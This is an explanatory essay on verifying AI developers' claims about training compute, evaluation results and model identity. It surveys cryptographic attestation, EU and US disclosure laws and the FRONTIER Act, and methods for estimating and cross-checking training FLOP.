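# Mandatory compute and model attestation for AI developers: what can be verified, and who has reason to comply

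## Three claims a developer can make, and what it takes to prove them

Compute and model attestation means backing a claim about an AI system with signed evidence that an outsider can check. The claims cover how much computing power was used to train a model, what its safety tests showed, and which model a company is running for its customers. Outsiders often have to take the developer's word for these claims. Under a mandatory scheme, a government would require developers to supply the evidence. Designers of these schemes borrow from company accounting, computer security and the inspection of nuclear material.

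Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, announces of its newest model, "We trained this model with 9×10^24 FLOP, it passed the biological-weapons test, and it is the model you are now using." A model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running the model on data and adjusting them a little at a time. Inference is the use of the finished weights to answer a request. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second would need about 260,000 days for Marlow's run, so about 2,600 such chips could finish it in 100 days. Marlow's figure is just under a threshold in EU law. The biological-weapons test measures how much the model would help someone trying to make such a weapon, and "passed" means that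 the model stayed below some limit, which Marlow may have chosen itself.

The sentence contains three claims (training compute, an evaluation result and model identity), and any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Marlow may have counted its operations honestly, but the model failed the test and Marlow serves customers a smaller one to save money. Or the model may have passed, but training took 3×10^25 FLOP, not the stated amount, and Marlow now serves a version it has since fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of data). Or customers may get exactly the weights Marlow describes, but the compute figure and evaluation result are both wrong.

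Evidence for one claim therefore does little to prove the others. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of large generative models, keeps separate records for this or a similar reason. A training record ties the architecture, dataset, training settings and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) to the resulting model. An evaluation record ties a model and a test dataset to a score, and a single inference has its own record. Fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) also have a separate record, since they produce a different model. Model identity therefore means which weights, at which precision and with which safeguards, produced an output. An evaluation result likewise includes both the score or finding and the settings the tester used, because the same weights may pass with their safeguards on and fail with them off.

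### Declaration, verification, attestation

Marlow has published a declaration, which is a statement that a developer makes about its model or its computing without attaching proof. It may be true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, uses "declared" for whatever an organisation reports about itself. It proposes that organisations declare far more than a headline number, including the weights, the training and usage data, the training code and intermediate results of the computation, all passed through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Even a declaration this full proves nothing by itself, but it gives a checker material to examine.

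Verification is any process by which someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or another state, tests whether a declaration is true. What a verifier can establish depends heavily on the claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, says that outsiders could check the amount and location of computing resources, the origin of training data and compliance with testing protocols, either now or soon. It also says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough. An outsider might well establish that Marlow ran the biological-weapons test by the agreed procedure, but no available procedure can establish the much larger claim that the model *could not* help with such a weapon.

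Attestation is signed evidence for a specific claim that others can check. The evidence comes from a person who answers for it or from hardware or software. People who work on product standards use the term a little differently. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO definition, in which an attestation is a statement, issued after a decision, that someone has demonstrated conformity with specified requirements. The entry calls a company's attestation about itself a "declaration", so a declaration in this sense is more than Marlow's bare sentence. The entry also warns that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

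### What a signature proves

To make a guarantee enforceable, legislators have to add a penalty, as they have for company accounts. In the United States, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must attach a written statement to each periodic financial report certifying that it complies with securities law, according to the statute reproduced in vLex's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years, according to FindLaw's text of the same section.

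The certificate shows an investor that two named people risk fines and prison if they knowingly certify a false report, but it doesn't prove that the report is right. An officer who signs a false report in good faith does not commit this crime. The threat gives officers a reason to ask hard questions before they sign, though it may give some a reason not to ask. If Marlow's chief executive signed the announcement on similar terms, the authorities would know whom to prosecute for a lie, but nobody outside Marlow would have counted the operations.

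A machine's attestation proves something else, using a few tools from cryptography. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. With a good hash, changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If Marlow publishes the fingerprint of its weights in advance, it has made a commitment. This doesn't reveal the weights, but anyone who later gets to compare the file with the fingerprint can detect a swap. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran.

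*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) puts all of these to work in a modest setting, a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. Before any assessment starts, the processor takes fingerprints of the running software, the model weights, the scoring rubric with its prompt, and the security settings, and chains them into one measurement, M. It then signs a report:

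A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

The bars mean the items follow one another in the signed message. The nonce is a fresh random number that stops anyone from presenting an old report as a new one. An auditor independent of the agency compares the report with a list of approved fingerprints, which the agency signed and put in a public log when it adopted its policy. The agency therefore cannot change the rubric later and claim that it had used the new one all along.

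The same binding stops a developer from reusing a claim about one model for another. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), the signed statement about a training run contains the fingerprint of the model file the run produced, so a developer cannot attach the statement to a different file. Likewise, a test certificate containing the fingerprint of Marlow's spring model would be useless for its autumn model. In the service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a program checks a model-identity claim every time the service starts. It compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with fixed fingerprints, and loads the model only if they match.

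All this shifts trust to other parties without removing the need for it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the reference vocabulary for machine attestation, distinguishes a device that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that compares the evidence with known good values, and a "relying party" that acts on the result. A customer of Marlow's would be a relying party. Marlow could carry a verifier's finding from customer to customer like a passport, or each customer could forward Marlow's raw evidence to the verifier, as an employer does with a background check. Either way, the verifier usually accepts the device's evidence because the manufacturer vouches for the device. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good state, which the RFC leaves open with the phrase "for some value of 'good'".

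Today's hardware is also not adequate for every verifier. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who share machines with strangers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between that product and one that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, expert estimates for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

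Better hardware would not solve another problem, which is that a signature shows only who said something or which code ran. A TEE will sign the results of a rigorous biological-weapons test or of ten trivial questions, and it cannot detect what Marlow left out. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for common technical protocols in AI governance, proposes signed and fingerprinted records of models, datasets and test scores. It concedes that bad inputs can still go into them, producing a record that is "formally complete but substantively unreliable". It argues that signing still makes deceit riskier, because a false claim can be proved false where previously it could only be disputed. That seems right, provided someone later learns the truth and can compare the claim with it.

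### False declarations and missing ones

A verifier has to ask whether what Marlow declared is accurate, and also whether Marlow left anything undeclared. Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme on this division, and split each half again. On the declared side, a developer may have lied about what it did, or it may have been "honest but non-compliant": it openly reports a deployment that lacked a required approval and hopes that nobody notices. On the undeclared side, a developer may run extra work in data centres that the verifier knows about, or in ones that it does not. A cheat will pick whichever route is least well guarded. If the checks on three of these routes would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the check on the remaining one only twice in ten, the scheme as a whole catches about two in ten. (The rule is approximate. It ignores, for instance, a cheat who spreads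 small violations over several routes.)

Nuclear inspection shows how easily inspectors can overlook what has been left out of a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. For about twenty years, it concentrated in practice on declared material at declared sites. After it uncovered Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, its governing board affirmed that inspectors must check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Completeness is still harder to establish. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states with comprehensive agreements had also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it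 could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any more.

The IAEA aims for "credible assurances" and states that absolute assurance is not possible (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The glossary defines undeclared material as material that a state is required to declare but has not. The same condition applies to AI. If no rule requires Marlow to report its failed experiments, an unreported experiment does not count as undeclared.

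Omissions affect Marlow's three claims to different degrees. The claim that Marlow trained the model with 9×10^24 FLOP implies that it used no more than that, so a verifier could confirm every operation Marlow reported and still miss an earlier run from which the model inherited its weights. Omissions are a milder problem for the test result, where the pass may be genuine but Marlow may have left out four earlier failures. They matter least for the identity claim. A customer who wants to know which weights produced an answer doesn't need an inventory of Marlow's data centres, and Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier can skip parts of their scheme for narrow, positive claims of this kind.

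### Why regulators start with compute

Many proposals begin with compute for practical reasons, even though it is the claim most open to omissions. Compute can be measured in operations per second and numbers of chips, whereas danger has no unit. Compute also requires hardware that takes up space, which makes it harder to hide. Baker and colleagues consider other things a verifier might track and conclude that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms fit on hardware too small to find.

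The supply of these chips is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them need barely affect the rest of the economy.

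Marlow has to secure its thousands of chips before training starts. It can test the model only once the model exists, and the question of which model customers are getting arises only once there are customers. The UN board describes a scheme that would use the stage before training. The developer would notify its government of a large run, and the company that rents out the chips would check for the notification before granting access.

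However, a count of operations is only a stand-in for what regulators care about. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may not capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They also expect any fixed limit to become easier to violate as chips improve and algorithms get more out of each operation. In a few years, a run of 9×10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it did for Marlow.

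## What developers must declare today, and what has been proposed

No law in the European Union or the United States yet requires a developer to back any of Marlow's three claims with technical proof. Legislators have so far required declarations and, in a few places, an outside auditor to check them.

These laws can require a developer to report how many operations it used to train a model, or they can use that number as a threshold above which other duties apply. The EU's AI Act does both. California's and New York's laws, and the main bill in Congress, use compute only as a threshold and don't require developers to report it.

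### The European Union requires the compute figure

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, each must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority. The documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation and the information listed in Annex XI, such as the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations). Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

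As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Marlow is well above that, so it must record its figure but need not publish it. Article 51 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Marlow's figure of 9×10^24 FLOP is 10% below that threshold. If the true figure were 3×10^25, Marlow would have to give the Commission a notification, a fuller account of its safety tests and a programme for managing the risks, so it has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

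The Commission can check what developers declare. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any further information it needs, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer under Article 101 for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

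### American law after Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty too. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences). They had to tell the federal government about their training activities, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each. The order did not require outside checks of the reports or set its own penalty for false ones. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but American legislators have kept its threshold of 10^26 operations.

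California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the laws that use this threshold. It covers developers that have trained a model above the threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

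SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company in that group. The law doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the less developed half, and the report calls on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

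New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern and also focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and they will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California added two laws in 2026, SB 813 on independent organisations that verify AI systems and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

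### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It also starts at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning together. Above that threshold, it classifies developers by their gross revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

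Every developer above the compute threshold would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, containing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report would have to list even the languages the model supports, but not its training compute. Large developers would also register with the Department of Commerce, giving their owners, addresses and contacts but no compute figure.

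A developer that undercounts its operations, and so puts itself below 10^26, files nothing, and the bill's ban on false statements in model reports applies only to reports that a developer files. Failing to file would still break the law, but somebody would have to discover the true figure, and the bill assigns nobody to check. An employee might disclose it, and the June discussion draft that preceded the bill protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section, although its sponsors split the draft into eleven bills and the protection may be in another of them.

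The bill provides two kinds of outside check on developers that file. In one, each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the lead auditor would sign the findings. The audit would be only as demanding as the framework, for which the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements.

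Very large developers would also retain an "independent verification organization", or IVO, with a federal licence. An IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would probably struggle to measure both on one scale. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and its lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. It would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But the bill shields a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

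A developer that knowingly makes a false statement would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day the violation continues would count separately. A false report left uncorrected for a year could therefore cost the developer up to $365 million, far more than under California's law. A careless error in a test result would not lead to a fine under this part of the bill, though it could in the EU.

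| Regime | Whom it covers | What they must declare | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training compute and evaluation results | AI Office or national authorities, on request; above 10^25, a notification to the Commission | The AI Office, which may test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
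| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk assessments and results | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No required auditor | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Risk assessments and results | The public; Department of Financial Services | The department's new office | $1 million, then $3 million |
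| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Risk assessments and results | The public; Department of Commerce | An annual auditor for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day |

None of these regimes requires a developer to show which model it is running for a given customer. If Marlow quietly replaced the tested model with a smaller one, a court might treat that as deceiving customers under ordinary consumer law, but the reporting rules in the table probably wouldn't cover it.

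The bill has made little progress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. On 19 November, Trahan instead released a summary of a revised version, without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covered a panel on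 1 December at which neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and the head of a technology trade group doubted how comprehensive any law would be.

### Other proposals, and a voluntary accord

According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, a House bill would require developers of foundation models to disclose details of the computing power used in training, along with summaries of their training data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the rules and enforce them as it enforces the law on unfair or deceptive practices, after at least two weeks' notice. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports a Senate measure that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

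The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, opposes laws requiring this sort of technical disclosure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish far more about how AI progress happens, and point out that Google released detailed results in 2022 on how compute, data and architecture relate to a model's abilities. They think leading companies in the United States and China mostly know the industry-level facts already, so publishing them would give little away. But they would leave this to industry norms, and would have Congress legislate only on risk management, incident reports, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Disclosure of training compute would apparently stay voluntary. They also recommend developing verification technology faster, for agreements between parties that don't trust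 each other.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to set binding safety standards and examine developers itself. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would choose accredited private verifiers but also undergo audits that the government assigns. Every quarter, they would file confidential disclosures, centred on "auditable metrics", about how far they have automated their own research. They would have four business days to report a material change. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from the group that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. None of these filings would prove a training-compute figure, but they could alert a regulator to a change in a company's research well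 before the next annual audit.

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Elon Musk. According to the Israeli news site ynet, each company is to set up four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls over what its models can do and how closely they follow their intended goals. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee. No law makes the accord enforceable, so a false statement under it carries no penalty of its own. In August the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White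 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Coverage by compute, revenue or research spending

The choice of threshold determines which companies have any of these duties. Marlow's 9×10^24 operations are just below the EU's higher threshold and about an eleventh of the American one. Even at 3×10^25 operations, Marlow would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

A compute threshold already excludes most small firms. With the chips in Marlow's example, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days and cost roughly $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's very large model is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if its own training used more than a third of the original compute. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable rule.

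Tests based on revenue and spending cover different companies. A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion over three years, trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and earned $60 million in revenue over the same period would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Its revenue would be too low for it to be one under SB 53. If it had earned only $40 million, it would not be a large developer under either law, although its model would be just as dangerous. Neither law would apply at all to a wealthy company that trained a model with 5×10^25 operations.

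*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the sponsors' June draft covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. Hendrix expected these to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The July bill lowered the revenue threshold and added one for research spending. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, argued that tying coverage to spending lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Spending seems a better guide than revenue to who is building the most capable models, since a laboratory can spend billions before it sells much. But companies must meet both thresholds, so the bill could still miss such a laboratory.

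Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold to account for this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

### Federal or state rules

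Much of the argument in Washington is about pre-emption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. Critics still attack the three-year clause. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, said "three years is a lifetime in AI". But the pre-emption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit. It covers fewer subjects, and bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

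The clause's list of barred subjects includes "attestation, or verification, by a person other than its developer", and disclosures about a model's training that relate to catastrophic risk. A state could therefore probably not require developers to prove their compute figures for safety reasons, and the federal law would not require the figures either. Trahan's November revision would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective.

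Industry bases its case for a single rule on cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on the panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His argument is plausible for AI rules in general, but weaker for frontier laws that begin at 10^26 operations, a threshold few small businesses will ever reach. One frontier developer has proposed a compromise in which Congress would adopt the content of the state laws and then pre-empt the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism."

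States have reason to doubt that the federal government would keep the stricter rules. Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, used the 10^26 threshold and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### How close the rules come to proof

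The signed certificates in the FRONTIER Act are attestations by people, like the certificates that executives attach to company accounts. The bill also requires developers to make the summaries in their model reports machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", and lets the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. None of these provisions requires developers to publish a fingerprint of their weights or produce a signed record from their hardware. In the EU, the Commission's power to test a model comes closer to independent evidence, but testing shows what the model can do, not how many operations went into it.

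Legislators would also have to decide what a checker should measure. Schruers made this point about audits on the December panel and suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. For training compute, an auditor with access to a developer's records could at least count the operations again, but neither the state laws in the table nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires anyone to do so.

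## Measuring training compute and checking a declared figure

Engineers estimate training compute rather than measuring it directly, based on either the size of the model and its training data or the chips used for training. Both calculations are simple multiplication, and because they use different inputs, a verifier can compare the results.

### Two ways to estimate

The estimate from the model needs the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and the number of training tokens, which are the short pieces of text the model processed. For each token, the computer first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So:

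training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, for outsiders to try this. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget that Meta's researchers give in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The estimate from the hardware is:

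training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. If they ran at 40% utilisation for 68 days (5.9×10^6 seconds), the total is:

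16,384 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.40 × (5.9×10^6) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

The 40% utilisation and the 68 days are assumptions. Both are typical (leading models usually take two to four months to train), so the match shows that Meta's figure is plausible for a cluster of that size, but does not independently confirm it. At 30% utilisation, the same total would take 90 days. A verifier would need Meta's logs to check the figure properly.

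Both formulas can also give wrong results. The rule of six leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama, a fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. The error can be much larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because only those active parameters should be counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, and gets 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1×10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

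A common mistake with the hardware formula is to use the wrong peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a verifier who assumes the wrong format will misestimate compute by a factor of about two.

### Using agreement as a check

Erben and colleagues would have developers report both estimates. A large gap between them would suggest a mistake or an undercount, but honest estimates also differ. Across 23 models for which developers had published the necessary details, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found differences of up to a factor of two. They therefore treat a gap as implausible in itself only when it exceeds a factor of ten. A smaller gap could still lead a regulator to ask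 for the inputs and a fuller justification, and a mismatch with other information from the developer would also count as evidence against the declared figure.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. The AI Act requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and a regulator could work back from this to hours of chip use. Marlow's chips each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a run of 9×10^24 FLOP would need about 6.3 million chip-hours and 9 gigawatt-hours, while a run of 3×10^25 FLOP would need 29 gigawatt-hours. If Marlow declared the smaller run and the meter on its training cluster showed the larger amount, Marlow would have to explain the difference. The meter would have to cover the training cluster alone, because a data centre may also be serving customers.

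A regulator could also compare the declared figure with the model's test scores. Larger training runs produce better average scores across many tests, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute might deserve a closer look. This comparison would hardly distinguish 0.8×10^25 FLOP from 1.5×10^25 FLOP, since better data or a better training method can also make a model score unusually well for its compute.

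Erben and colleagues would use the hardware estimate if they had to choose one method. A company reveals less about its secrets by disclosing its chip count than by disclosing its model's design, and outsiders can sometimes check the chip count against public information or a compute provider's records. They would accept averages across the cluster, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips a component fails about every half hour and a separate log for each chip would be unmanageable.

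All of these checks rely mostly on information from the developer, a weakness the experts acknowledge. If the declared chips, run time, tokens and energy use are all false but consistent with each other, the estimates will agree on a false total. Comparing the estimates is a good way to find careless errors and clumsy lies, but detecting a careful lie would require access to the hardware or to records the developer did not write, such as a cloud provider's, or a cryptographic proof of the training.

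### A false figure within the normal spread

Suppose a developer uses 1.5×10^25 FLOP and reports 0.8×10^25. The true figure is 1.9 times the reported one, a gap within the range that methods used honestly can produce. The reported figure also puts the model below the EU's threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission. A regulator who independently estimated 1.5×10^25 could question the report, but the developer could reply that estimates often differ by this much.

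The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a tighter standard. Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 0.8×10^25, this allows a true value of up to 1.04×10^25, so 1.5×10^25 is far outside the margin. A developer that knew the true figure would have failed the standard, but it is difficult to show that it knew. Developers are also expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which would give an investigator something to test.

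The 30% margin also causes trouble for honest developers. If Marlow's 9×10^24 is off by the permitted amount, the true figure could be 1.17×10^25, and Marlow should have notified the Commission. One remedy would be to require notification whenever the top of the permitted range crosses the threshold, which would cover any developer reporting more than about 7.7×10^24. Some would notify needlessly, but that seems a minor problem compared with a missed notification.

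Reporting both estimates would also allow them to be averaged, which stops a developer from picking the more convenient of two honest numbers. Suppose 0.8×10^25 and 1.5×10^25 are honest estimates of the same run. Under the guidelines, the developer could report the lower one if it judged that method more accurate. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is 1.1×10^25 and above the threshold. The annex of their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, and the choice can matter. For estimates of 0.75×10^25 and 1.4×10^25, the geometric mean is just above the threshold and the harmonic mean just below. Averaging does little about a developer who has understated both estimates.

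The experts defend a loose tolerance by arguing that compute thresholds work in steps of ten, so a factor of two rarely matters. That is fair for a model at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, but for one near the EU threshold of 10^25, a factor of two decides whether the extra duties apply. The experts also recommend raising that threshold to 10^26, but the same uncertainty would then affect models near the new threshold.

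### What counts as training

Even perfect logs would not settle the total, because people disagree about which operations to count. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but lists exceptions. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) takes the broadest approach, starting with everything the developer spent on the project.

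| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, except training separate reward models | Count, including attempts the model generates to learn from | Count |
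| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Count | Exclude if it only reduces risk |

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data. Erben and colleagues would also exclude reusable data that is private, since an auditor would struggle to identify it. They concede that this is in tension with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include in the compute count.

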